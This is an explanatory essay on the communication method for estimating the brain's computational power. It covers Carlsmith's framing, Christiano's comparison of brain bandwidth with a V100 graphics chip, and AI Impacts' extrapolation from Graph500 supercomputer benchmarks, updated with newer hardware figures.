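# The communication method for estimating the brain's computational power

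## What the method is and how its argument runs

The communication method estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain. It starts from how much information the brain moves, how far and how fast, and infers how much calculation a computer would need to do the brain's work. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, presents it last of four methods and examines it the least. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts in neuroscience and other fields.

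### The question

Carlsmith measures computing power in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating point number is stored as a string of digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation, and a floating point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two such numbers. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip from 2017, performs about 1e14 (10 to the power 14) of these operations per second.

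He asks what evidence the brain provides that some number of FLOP/s would let a computer perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. A task here is just a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, and, within a week, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer would. He leaves aside whether the computer would be conscious.

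Open Philanthropy wanted an estimate of the brain's computational power because it makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, and so needs a view on when such AI might arrive. Older forecasts, notably those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, emphasised when computer hardware would equal the brain. Hardware also needs software, and the right software may be very hard to create. In machine learning, though, software is produced by training, which involves running a system many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself. The computation needed to run a system therefore affects the computation needed to train it, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was building a forecast on that link.

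Showing that an amount of computation is enough doesn't show that it is the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is an old bridge across the same river. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a sufficient number, but not the smallest number that would work. If it is steel, the builder can still try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job, though asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until someone specifies the purpose of the comparison. Similarly, asking how much computation would be enough to match the brain doesn't assume that neurons perform floating point operations.

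Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argues in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* that over a wide enough range of tasks, the brain will do at least one of them almost as efficiently as possible while using much of its capacity. If so, a figure that is enough cannot be far above the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

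His four methods all reason from the brain to a number of FLOP/s:

- The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- The functional method takes an artificial system that does roughly the job of one part of the brain and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method looks for a ceiling in the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit.
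- The communication method uses the brain's internal traffic as evidence about its computation.

### Neurons and spikes

The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its end into many branches, and each branch meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, across a very thin gap. This junction is called a synapse. Most estimates put the number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000.

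When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, which makes that neuron more or less likely to spike. One spike arrives at thousands of synapses, and Carlsmith calls each arrival a "spike through synapse".

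Neurons influence one another in other ways. Some release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, some connect through direct electrical junctions, and the electric fields around active neurons may affect their neighbours. Non-neuronal cells called glia also send signals. All that matters for this method is how much information these channels can carry, how far and how quickly.

### Bandwidth, and why a processor sits idle

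Communication bandwidth is how fast a system can send a given amount of information over a given distance. For computers, Carlsmith counts traffic between a chip's processing units and its memory, and also traffic between chips, since a machine that matches the brain might need many of them.

Bandwidth can limit how fast a machine calculates. For example, a machine that can do 1,000 additions a second needs 2,000 numbers a second to run at full speed, because each addition takes two numbers. If the wire from memory delivers only 200, the machine completes 100 additions a second and is idle 90% of the time. A faster adder would not increase the output, but doubling the wire's capacity would double it. Once the wire delivers 2,000 numbers a second, more capacity no longer helps, and only a faster adder would increase the output. These figures assume that each number is used once. If the machine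 can store each number and use it in ten different additions, 200 numbers a second are enough to keep it fully busy, so the right ratio of bandwidth to computing speed depends on the task.

FLOP/s estimates for the brain leave this problem out. Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and other resources are adequate, and estimates only the operations. He acknowledges that a computer with the right number of FLOP/s could still fail to match the brain because it lacked those other resources, and his understanding is that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI or in brain modelling. The communication method does consider bandwidth, but as evidence about the FLOP/s figure, not as a second requirement.

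### The two premises

The argument has a simple form:

1. The brain's communication profile is X.
2. If the brain's communication profile is X, then Y FLOP/s is probably enough to match what it can do.

The first premise requires measuring the brain's communication profile, which is more than one number because a system may move a lot of information over short distances and very little over long ones. One way to measure it is to list the mechanisms that carry information in the brain, with the rate and reach of each. Axons are the main carriers over long distances and dendrites over short ones. The other channels are plausibly minor. Christiano thinks so because a sizeable part of the brain's energy and volume goes to axons, which would be strange if it had a better channel available. According to the endnotes in Open Philanthropy's edition of the report, spikes use about 16% of the cortex's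 energy, and white matter, which is largely axons, fills about 30% of the brain's volume.

The second premise requires a rule for converting bytes moved into operations performed, and that rule has to come from machines people built, because those are the ones whose operations people can count. The argument for applying it to the brain is that brains and chips face a similar trade-off. A chip designer has to divide limited energy and silicon between moving data and calculating. Brains also have limited energy and space, and animals whose brains divided them badly would have lost out to others. If chips and brains both strike a sensible balance, knowing how much a brain communicates should help in estimating how much it computes.

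In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano suggests that splitting a budget evenly between two complementary resources is reasonable under a wide range of assumptions. For example, suppose performance depends on communication multiplied by computation, and each gets half the budget. Moving half of communication's share to computation cuts communication by half and raises computation by half, so their product falls to 75% of its former level.

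Even a perfect balance between computation and communication would establish only how much energy or space the brain uses for computing. Converting that into FLOP/s requires assuming that biology is roughly as efficient at computation, relative to communication, as silicon is. Christiano grants that biology might be far better. He replies that extra computation adds less and less when communication stays fixed, so a machine with more bandwidth than the brain might match its overall performance with less computation. This reply helps estimate how much computation would be enough to match the brain, but not how much the brain itself performs.

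Carlsmith raises further difficulties for this premise. The best balance differs from task to task, as it did with the adding machine. The ratio of communication to computation in human-built computers has changed over the years, so the result depends on which computers one compares with the brain. Human designers and evolution also work under different constraints.

### Evidence, and where a bound comes in

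Carlsmith treats the brain's bandwidth as evidence about how much it computes, not as a strict upper bound. His second premise is qualified with "probably", so a brain that moves X bytes a second could still perform more than Y operations a second.

Communication does not set a strict limit on computation in general, because a system can calculate a great deal while communicating little. For example, finding out whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true can take an enormous amount of computation, even though the formula may be short and the answer is a single bit. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano raises the possibility that a neuron could in principle receive such a problem through its synapses and send out only the answer. Heavy traffic doesn't prove heavy computation either, since a machine that copies files all day moves plenty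 of data and calculates almost nothing. The method instead gives a reason to find some combinations of communication and computation implausible in a system shaped by evolution. A brain with modest bandwidth and the equivalent of 1e20 FLOP/s would look badly designed, since some of the energy and volume used for computation would have been more useful for communication.

A computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron must move at least as much information between the simulated neurons as the simulation requires, however fast its processors are. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats the brain's traffic as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's neural connections and firing. (TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a benchmark of how fast a computer follows the links in a large network.) This bound applies to bandwidth, and only for simulations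 at that level of detail, not for an AI system that does the same tasks by other means.

The bandwidth figure is useful even if the FLOP/s estimate proves wrong. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors, and no longer raw processing power.

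### Why start from communication

The method infers the brain's computational power from its communication, so it is only useful if communication is easier to measure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, thinks it is much easier. Spikes appear to carry most of the brain's long-distance traffic, and the information in a spike is fairly simple to estimate. Errors about spike timing also have little effect on the estimate. AI Impacts points out that if a neuron could fire at twice as many distinguishable moments, each message would gain only one bit.

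Computation has no such natural unit. In an appendix included in full in Open Philanthropy's edition, Carlsmith notes that the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses, so anyone who counts operations must first justify what they count. The advantage of communication fades at short range. Christiano observes that a multiplication inside a chip consists mostly of moving bits around. Much of what happens inside a dendrite could also count as either communication or computation.

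AI Impacts adds that a communication estimate would be a fairly independent check on existing estimates of the brain's computation, such as those by Moravec and Kurzweil. The group knew of no estimate of the brain's total communication. The two kinds of estimate are only partly independent, since both may use the same uncertain synapse counts and firing rates.

The group also suspects that communication is the brain's bottleneck, partly because connections increase faster than processors as a computer grows, and partly because the brain devotes so many resources to axons. The second reason is weaker than it looks. It shows that axons are useful enough to justify the resources they use, but in a well-balanced system the last unit of energy adds roughly the same benefit wherever it is used.

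### The method's standing

Carlsmith takes most of these ideas from others. Christiano made the general argument from comparable communication to comparable computation, along with a rough comparison between the brain and a graphics chip. AI Impacts made the extrapolation from supercomputers. Carlsmith sets out both in a few pages. He says that he has not vetted the numbers, does not put much weight on them, and includes the method "mostly in the hopes of prompting further work".

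He regards little of the evidence for any of the four methods as conclusive, and he suspects that the experts he happened to speak to leaned towards lower FLOP/s requirements. He also names two pieces of missing research, one for each premise of the communication method: an estimate of the bandwidth available in the brain at different distances, and an account of what governs the balance between communication and computation in human-built computers across different tasks, and how far the same rules hold for a brain.

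## Comparing the brain with a graphics chip

Christiano starts with the information in a single spike and scales it up to estimate the communication across the whole brain. He then compares that estimate with the bandwidth of a V100 graphics chip and uses the chip's FLOP/s as a guide to the brain's. Open Philanthropy's notes on his conversations with Carlsmith record the inputs and totals.

### How much a spike carries

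A neuron's spikes all look alike, so they carry information only through their timing. Suppose a neuron fires once a second and a shift of one millisecond makes a difference to the cell receiving the spike. The spike then has 1,000 possible timings, so it carries about 10 bits (log2(1000)). If microseconds mattered, it would have a million possible timings and carry about 20 bits, so a thousandfold change in the assumed precision only doubles the estimate.

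This assumes exactly one spike every second. A real neuron may fire twice in one second and not at all in the next, and that variation can carry information too. If every millisecond has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a spike, the neuron can send at most 11.4 bits a second. The firing rate affects the maximum more than this variation does. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* (Harris, Jolivet and colleagues, 2015) puts the average for neurons in the central nervous system at about 4 spikes a second. At that rate the maximum is about 38 bits a second, or 9.4 bits per spike.

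Real neurons fall short of these maximums. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (*Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*) recorded from a motion-sensitive neuron in a fly while showing it moving stripes. They measured how much the spike train varied overall, then subtracted the variation that remained when they repeated the same movement, since that part carried no information about the stripes. At a resolution of 3 milliseconds, the total variation was 157 bits a second. About half of it, 78 bits a second or 1.8 bits per spike, was information about the movement. A small set of recordings from monkey visual cortex gave about 2 bits per spike.

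Harris and colleagues found more information per spike in slices of rat brain. They stimulated axons from the eye with spike trains that retinal cells had produced in response to natural scenes. The incoming trains carried 4.9 bits per spike, and the trains leaving the next neuron carried 4.7. Earlier studies they cite found 1.5 to 3.6 bits per spike in guinea pigs and cats.

So 10 bits per spike looks two to five times too high. But bandwidth depends on bits per second, and the errors partly cancel because neurons probably fire more than once a second on average. Information per spike and firing rate also trade off within a cell. Boissonnet, Tripodi and Asari (2023), in *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, found that retinal cells in awake mice fire about 20 more spikes a second than under anaesthesia but send about as much information per second, so each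 spike carries less.

*Coding Strategies in Monkey V1 and Inferior Temporal Cortices* reports about 3 bits a second in the spike counts of neurons in two visual areas of the cortex. If the neurons sustained the rate they reach just after a picture appears, they would carry about 20 bits a second in one area and 5 in the other. Christiano's 10 bits a second is between those two figures. These experiments measure only information about the picture on the screen, and some of the remaining variation in the spikes may matter to other neurons.

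### From one spike to the whole brain

If each neuron sends 10 bits a second, 1e11 neurons send 1e12 bits a second, or about 1e11 bytes. This matches Christiano's figure for short-distance communication, in which each neuron can reach about 10 million neighbours. Rates of 3 and 20 bits a second per neuron would give about 4e10 and 2.5e11 bytes a second. Christiano expects more traffic at very short distances but does not estimate how much.

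For long distances, he starts from the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. He counts roughly 1e8 axons, which would carry about 1e8 bytes a second. His bound for all long-distance communication is ten times higher, at 1e9 bytes a second, which leaves room for long axons that stay within one hemisphere.

A newer estimate suggests that this allowance is about right, or slightly too small. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) started with brain scans of 1,065 people. The scans show the relative strength of connections but not the number of axons. To convert one to the other, Rosen and Halgren used the corpus callosum, whose axon density anatomists have measured under the microscope. They multiplied that density by the callosum's cross-sectional area to get 2.6e8 axons, then worked out how many axons each unit of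 scan signal represented. Applying this conversion to the whole cortex gave 2.43e9 axons running between 360 cortical areas.

At 10 bits a second each, those axons carry about 3e9 bytes a second, three times Christiano's bound. About half of them only reach a neighboring area, and leaving those out gives 1.5e9. When Rosen and Halgren repeated the analysis with a different reconstruction of the same scans, they found 8.4e8 axons, or about 1e9 bytes a second. They think their counts for individual connections are probably right to within a factor of ten. Axons at the higher count would fill about 96% of the white matter, so there's little room for more unless the axons are thinner than anatomists believe.

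The median pair of areas within a hemisphere is linked by only about 6,200 axons. At 10 bits a second each, these carry a total of 62,000 bits a second, roughly the speed of a late-1990s telephone modem.

### The V100 comparison

A V100 can move about 1e12 bytes a second to and from its memory, and about 3e11 bytes a second to other chips. Carlsmith compares these with Christiano's figures for the brain, which he labels "not vetted". The last column below divides the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s by the ratio of its bandwidth to the brain's.

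| Distance | V100 | Brain | V100's advantage | FLOP/s if computation scales with bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1e12 bytes/s | 1e11 bytes/s | 10 times | 1e13 |
| Long | 3e11 bytes/s | 1e9 bytes/s | 300 times | 3e11 |

Christiano doesn't do this division. He concludes only that, if we knew nothing else, the brain's computational capacity would probably be less than or comparable to a V100's, so 1e14 FLOP/s or less. The two rows differ by a factor of 30, so the brain is not simply a scaled-down V100. His caution seems right, because the argument gives no reason to trust one row over the other. Using Rosen and Halgren's higher count would raise the second row's estimate to 1e12.

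Christiano matches traffic between nearby neurons with traffic between a chip and its memory because both give access to about the same amount of stored information. Ten million neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each have 1e10 to 1e11 synapses in total. At about a byte per synapse, that is close to the V100's 3e10 bytes of memory. He uses the same reasoning to match long-distance axons with the links in a cluster of V100s.

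### Are machines that match on one dimension likely to match on another?

Inferring similar computation from similar bandwidth requires a further argument. The simplest is that if two computers are comparable in one respect that matters to performance, and nobody can measure them in another, the median guess should be that they are comparable in both. Carlsmith uses the analogy of two cooks. Someone who has tasted only the crusts of their cheesecakes, and thinks the two equally good, should guess that the fillings are about equal as well, because the crusts are evidence of general skill that each cook presumably applied to the fillings too.

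The argument gives a median estimate but not the spread around it, which could easily be several orders of magnitude. The analogy also assumes that evolution and Nvidia build with similar materials. Evolution uses ion channels and membranes while Nvidia uses transistors, so one could be much worse than the other at moving information without being any worse at processing it.

Carlsmith points out that anyone who uses the argument also has to take into account everything else they know about the two machines. Power is the milder complication. A V100 draws 300 watts and the brain about 20, so the chip uses 15 times the power to move ten times the bytes over short distances. The bytes moved per joule are therefore within a factor of two. If the two also matched in computation per joule, the brain would perform about 7e12 FLOP/s, close to the first row of the table.

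Applying the same reasoning to memory gives an estimate thousands of times higher than the 1e14 FLOP/s or less from bandwidth. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that each stores at least 4.7 bits. Rounding up to a byte per synapse, he finds that storing all this information would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Those chips would perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s and draw roughly 1 to 10 megawatts.

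The number of chips that some brain simulations need depends on memory. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), networks of 1.5 billion neurons ran on 100 graphics chips when each neuron had 100 synapses. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, they ran on 1,000 chips, because the extra synapses needed more storage. Simulations can also use more computation to reduce the memory they need. According to Carlsmith's endnotes, Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights in his simulation, so he had the computer regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

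The cluster's FLOP/s figure is probably still too high, because it assumes that every byte of memory comes with a V100's share of processing. A V100 can read its entire memory about 30 times a second. If the brain's neurons fire once a second, a computer would need to look up each synapse's weight only about once a second, which means reading 1e14 to 1e15 bytes a second. At the V100's ratio of about 100 FLOP per byte read, the estimate falls to between 1e16 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

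This is still a thousand or more times higher than 1e13, because the two estimates use different definitions of communication. Christiano counts a spike once, however many synapses it reaches. In the lookup figure, each arrival counts separately, as in AI Impacts' TEPS estimate. Both ways of counting are defensible. The brain stores the weight in the synapse, so only the spike has to travel, whereas a chip usually has to fetch the weight from memory. But the V100's 1e12 bytes a second includes those fetches, so Christiano's comparison counts traffic for the chip that the brain doesn't need.

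### The even split

Christiano's other argument is about how a good designer would divide a budget between communication and computation. It needs a production function, a formula for the performance that each combination of the two would produce. He would start with something like logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a resource adds the same benefit, though he says a realistic model would be much messier. His rule of thumb for such functions is to split the budget evenly, since half the budget is probably enough to get at least half of the most that either resource could contribute.

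For example, suppose performance is C^s × K^(1−s), where C is spending on communication, K is spending on computation, and s is a number between 0 and 1. The best share of spending for communication is then s. If s is 0.75, the best split is three to one in favor of communication, but an even split gives 88% of the best performance. For any s, an even split gives at least half of the best performance.

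That makes it a safe choice for a designer who doesn't know s, but it is weaker evidence about a design that already exists. Evolution had a long time to find the best split, and in this model the best split could be anything. For example, if every operation needs one number delivered, and delivery takes 35 times the resources of the operation itself, a sensible designer would give delivery 35 times the resources.

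In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts. They count both spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication.

Other estimates divide the energy differently. One that Carlsmith cites in his endnotes attributes 44% of the cortex's energy to synaptic processes, 16% to spikes and 15% to keeping neurons at their resting voltage. Computation uses nearly three times as much energy as spikes if all the synaptic energy counts as computation, but hardly any energy is left for computation if it counts as communication.

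Estimates of how much energy spikes and synapses use have also changed. Early calculations attributed more energy to spikes than to synapses. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex*, they probably assumed too low a chance that a spike triggers the release of chemicals, and a corrected calculation makes synapses the largest use of energy. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* adds that spikes in mammals use less energy than older, squid-based estimates implied, which shifts the balance further towards synapses. An even split between communication and computation is compatible with some of these estimates, but only because nobody has settled which of the two synapses belong to.

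The evidence from chips is no clearer. Christiano says that current supercomputers use comparable amounts of energy for communication and computation, if communication within chips is included. But *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. For communication and computation to use similar amounts of energy, a chip would have to reuse what it fetches tens of thousands of times, or get most of its numbers from much closer storage.

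If the brain used as much energy per FLOP as a graphics chip, even a generous share of its energy would support few FLOP/s. A V100 uses about 3e-12 joules per FLOP, counting everything on the chip. At that rate, half of the brain's 20 watts would support about 3e12 FLOP/s, and Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts would support 3e10. Both figures assume that the brain and the chip use the same energy per operation, and no energy audit can test that assumption.

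Different pressures also shaped brains and chips. When Harris and colleagues artificially strengthened the synapse they were studying, it could carry up to about four times as much information, but at that strength it carried less than half as much information per unit of energy. Its natural strength was close to the most energy-efficient one. If that holds widely, the brain's modest bandwidth reflects the need to save energy and is weaker evidence of how much communication its computations could use. It is not clear that it does, because Boissonnet and colleagues argue that the busy firing they saw in awake mice does not fit the idea that the retina minimises energy use. Unlike brains, chips also have to be convenient to program. Christiano thinks that traditional processors have a lot of bandwidth for their computing power partly because software is easier to write when a program can work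 on anything in memory.

### Changing the reference machine

Christiano notes that the ratio of computation to communication in traditional CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, would imply a very low figure for the brain. The table below uses manufacturers' specifications to show how much the choice of machine matters. It multiplies the brain's 1e11 bytes a second by each machine's FLOP per byte. The computing speed of AMD's EPYC 9654, a server CPU, is calculated from its 96 cores running at 2.4 GHz with 32 operations per cycle. The other machines are the V100 and Ironwood, an AI chip that Google announced in 2025.

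| Machine | Precision | FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (bytes/s) | FLOP per byte | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9654 | 32-bit | 7.4e12 | 4.6e11 | 16 | 2e12 |
| V100 | 32-bit | 1.6e13 | 9e11 | 17 | 2e12 |
| V100 | 16-bit | 1.25e14 | 9e11 | 140 | 1e13 |
| Ironwood | 16-bit | 2.3e15 | 7.4e12 | 310 | 3e13 |

At 32-bit precision, the server CPU and the V100 give the same estimate for the brain. The V100's higher figure comes from circuits built to multiply grids of 16-bit numbers, the main operation in neural networks. Ironwood runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which raises the implied figure for the brain to about 6e13.

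The spread from 2e12 to 6e13 comes entirely from differences between chips, since every estimate uses the same bandwidth for the brain. If synapses store only about 5 bits each, that is some reason to prefer the higher estimates, which use low-precision arithmetic. But chip designers moved to lower precision because neural networks tolerate it and the arithmetic takes fewer resources, and the estimate will change again when they next change the ratio of computation to bandwidth.

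## Extrapolating from supercomputers

AI Impacts counts the signals arriving at the brain's synapses and converts the count into FLOP/s using supercomputers as a reference. It first published the count in May 2015. The resulting estimate for the brain is about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 30,000 times the 1e13 FLOP/s estimated from a V100's memory bandwidth.

### The Graph500 benchmark

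The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, uses a program called Linpack that solves a very large system of linear equations. Linpack does many calculations with each number it fetches from memory, so a machine can score well with modest bandwidth. The Graph500 ranking, which began in 2010, is for work that consists mostly of moving data. According to *854.graph500_s*, a benchmark description from SPEC, which publishes processor tests, Graph500 was originally meant to help the US Department of Defense buy computers for data-intensive tasks that floating-point benchmarks could not address.

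A graph in this sense is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The Graph500 program generates a random list of edges, builds a graph from it and picks 64 nodes as starting points. From each one it runs a breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then all of their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. For each node, the program records the node from which the search reached it, then checks that these records form a valid search tree. The score is the number of edges in the searched graph divided by the search time, given in traversed edges per second (TEPS) or billions of TEPS (GTEPS).

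The search involves almost no arithmetic. A supercomputer has to spread the graph over thousands of processors, and because the edges are random, most lead to a node on another processor. The machine therefore spends nearly all its time fetching and sending data.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

In AI Impacts' analogy, neurons are nodes, synapses are edges, and a spike through a synapse is a traversal. A brain can't run the benchmark, but the number of spikes that pass through its synapses each second is a simple product:

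(1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate. Harris and colleagues give an average of 4 spikes a second for the central nervous system, which would put the total at 7e14 to 1.3e15, above the top of the range. The calculation also requires the average rate across synapses, while the usual figures are averages across neurons. If neurons that fire more often have more synapses, the true total is higher. AI Impacts assumes the two averages are similar.

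To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* uses the top eight machines on the Graph500 list, all of which were also on the TOP500. Many of them used only some of their cores (processing units) for the graph search, so AI Impacts reduced their FLOP/s in proportion. The median ratio was 1.9 GTEPS per trillion FLOP/s (about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS), and the mean was 1.7 (about 590 FLOP/s per TEPS). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies the median to the brain and gets 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the ratio is likely to be in brains.

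The ratio of 530 FLOP/s to one traversed edge per second describes the machines people had chosen to build. A machine that could follow a billion edges a second usually also had enough arithmetic units for about 5e11 FLOP/s. The ratio does not measure the arithmetic needed to traverse an edge, because a breadth-first search makes very little use of a machine's floating-point circuits, and the FLOP/s score comes from a separate run of Linpack.

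### How similar the eight machines were

AI Impacts calls the ratio consistent, at around 1 to 2 GTEPS per trillion FLOP/s. But six of the top eight machines on the November 2014 Graph500 list were IBM Blue Gene/Qs, and the other two were Fujitsu's K computer and China's Tianhe-2. The Blue Gene/Qs share a processor and differ mainly in size, which largely explains why the ratio is nearly constant.

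The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS varies with size even among Blue Gene/Q machines. Sequoia, the largest Blue Gene/Q and the leader of the list, had 1.6 million cores and a Linpack score of 1.7e16 FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2014). That is 720 FLOP/s per TEPS. At the same FLOP/s per core, a Blue Gene/Q with 65,536 cores has a ratio of about 500. This fits AI Impacts' expectation that communication becomes more of a bottleneck as computers grow. A machine that matched the brain's TEPS would be about as large as Sequoia or larger, so 720 is a better guide than the median, and using it raises the estimate by nearly 40%.

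Correcting for unused cores lowers Tianhe-2's ratio from about 16,000 FLOP/s per TEPS to about 1,000. The machine ran the graph search on 196,608 cores, while TOP500's *November 2014* (2014) lists it with 3.12 million. The correction wrongly treats all cores as equal. The graph search used 24 cores in each node, the number in two of the machine's 12-core CPUs, so it probably left idle the accelerator chips that do most of Tianhe-2's arithmetic. Whether those chips should count depends on whether the brain's tasks would need them, which the estimate is meant to determine.

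### The assumptions

AI Impacts lists several assumptions behind the analogy, including that only communication between neurons counts. It accepts that this may miss some of the brain's communication, but argues that long-distance communication takes place between neurons and is probably a bottleneck by itself. That is a good reason to count long axons, but a weaker one to use the TEPS figure, which counts every synapse however close the two neurons are. If a computer also had to simulate the branches of each dendrite separately, every neuron would become a small network and the total would rise.

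Another assumption is that traversing an edge is equivalent to a spike. One AI Impacts author expected the information they carry to differ by less than a factor of two. A traversal probably carries more. Sequoia's graph had 2^41 nodes, so identifying one takes 41 bits, while the experiments described earlier found about 2 to 5 bits in a spike. But a computer simulating a brain would need addresses too, so this difference matters less than it seems.

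A more important difference is that only the first arrival at a node has any effect in a breadth-first search, whereas a neuron adds up all its arrivals, each weighted by the strength of its synapse. A simulation therefore needs a memory lookup and at least one operation for every arrival. Fast search programs can do less work. Several entries on the June 2025 Graph500 list use direction optimisation, in which the program checks the neighbours of each unreached node and stops when it finds one it has already reached. The score still includes the edges the program skipped. A brain simulation could not skip them, so TEPS scores overstate how many spikes through synapses a machine could handle, and the conversion to FLOP/s gives too low a figure.

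AI Impacts also assumes that differences in the shape of the graph matter little. Nodes in the benchmark have 32 links on average, and neurons have 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. Sequoia's graph had 22 times as many nodes as the brain has neurons, but a tenth to a fifth as many edges as the brain has synapses. AI Impacts argues that the number of edges is what matters, because ten connected nodes with ten links each are much like one node with about 90 links. It expects the computation needed for a search to grow in proportion to edges × log(edges). By that formula, a graph with as many edges as the brain has synapses would need only 5 to 7% more computation per edge than Sequoia's.

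Where the edges lead probably matters more. Random edges are hard for a computer to handle, but many of the brain's connections are short, so a simulation could keep neighbouring neurons on the same processor and send much less over the network. This would make the FLOP/s estimate too high, while the skipped edges make it too low. AI Impacts has no figure for either effect.

### Newer machines

Sequoia's record of 2.4e13 TEPS was near the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain. By November 2025 the record was 17 times higher, at 4.1e14 TEPS, which is almost two thirds of the range's upper end. NVIDIA set it with 8,192 of its H100 graphics chips, on a graph about the size of Sequoia's.

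The Linpack record has grown faster, from 3.4e16 FLOP/s in November 2014 to 2.2e18 in November 2026, a 65-fold increase. The 2026 leader was LineShine, a Chinese machine (TOP500 2026). The table below compares Sequoia with four machines on the June 2025 Graph500 list. The Linpack scores for Frontier and Aurora come from TOP500 (2025), Fugaku's from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and Eos's from another TOP500 list. These scores include AI Impacts' correction for unused cores, except for Aurora's, because the two rankings count its cores differently. The last column applies each machine's ratio to AI Impacts' TEPS range for the brain.

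| Machine | TEPS | Linpack FLOP/s | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia (2014) | 2.4e13 | 1.7e16 | 720 | 1e16 to 5e17 |
| Fugaku | 2.0e14 | 4.2e17 | 2,100 | 4e16 to 1e18 |
| Eos | 3.9e13 | 1.2e17 | 3,100 | 6e16 to 2e18 |
| Aurora | 6.9e13 | 1.0e18 | 15,000 | 3e17 to 9e18 |
| Frontier | 3.0e13 | 1.3e18 | 44,000 | 8e17 to 3e19 |

The newer ratios are 3 to 60 times Sequoia's, but much of the difference seems to come from software. On an earlier Graph500 list, Fugaku scored 1.4e14 TEPS with the same number of cores, which gives a ratio of 3,000. Eos uses the same H100 chips as NVIDIA's record run, and its Linpack score is 3.6e13 FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, the record cluster has about 3e17 FLOP/s, or 730 FLOP/s per TEPS, which is almost exactly Sequoia's ratio. Frontier ran a search program derived from the one for Fugaku, which has no graphics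 chips, so Frontier's graphics chips may have contributed little to the search, though they produce nearly all of its Linpack score.

The low ratios are more informative because they show what hardware can do when the program is well tuned. But the ratio could fall much further, since a breadth-first search needs no floating-point arithmetic and a designer could leave out the hardware for it. A University of Pennsylvania entry runs on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. It reached 7.8e11 TEPS, about a thirtieth of Sequoia's score, on a much smaller graph. A machine like that could match the brain's TEPS with hardly any FLOP/s, but this wouldn't show that hardly any FLOP/s are enough to do what the brain does.

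The ratio also depends on numerical precision. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, but an H100 can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, nearly 30 times its Linpack rate. Using the 16-bit rate would raise the record cluster's ratio to about 20,000. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' page made a similar objection and suggested that the brain is closer to an 8-bit processor than a 64-bit one.

### How the ratio depends on the task

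The TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark that solves equations in which most coefficients are zero. The machine does only a few operations with each number it fetches, so bandwidth limits its speed. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists El Capitan, an American machine with a Linpack score of 1.8e18 FLOP/s, at 1.7e16 on HPCG, or about 1% as much. Fugaku scores 1.6e16, nearly 4% of its Linpack score. El Capitan is therefore four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 9% faster on HPCG.

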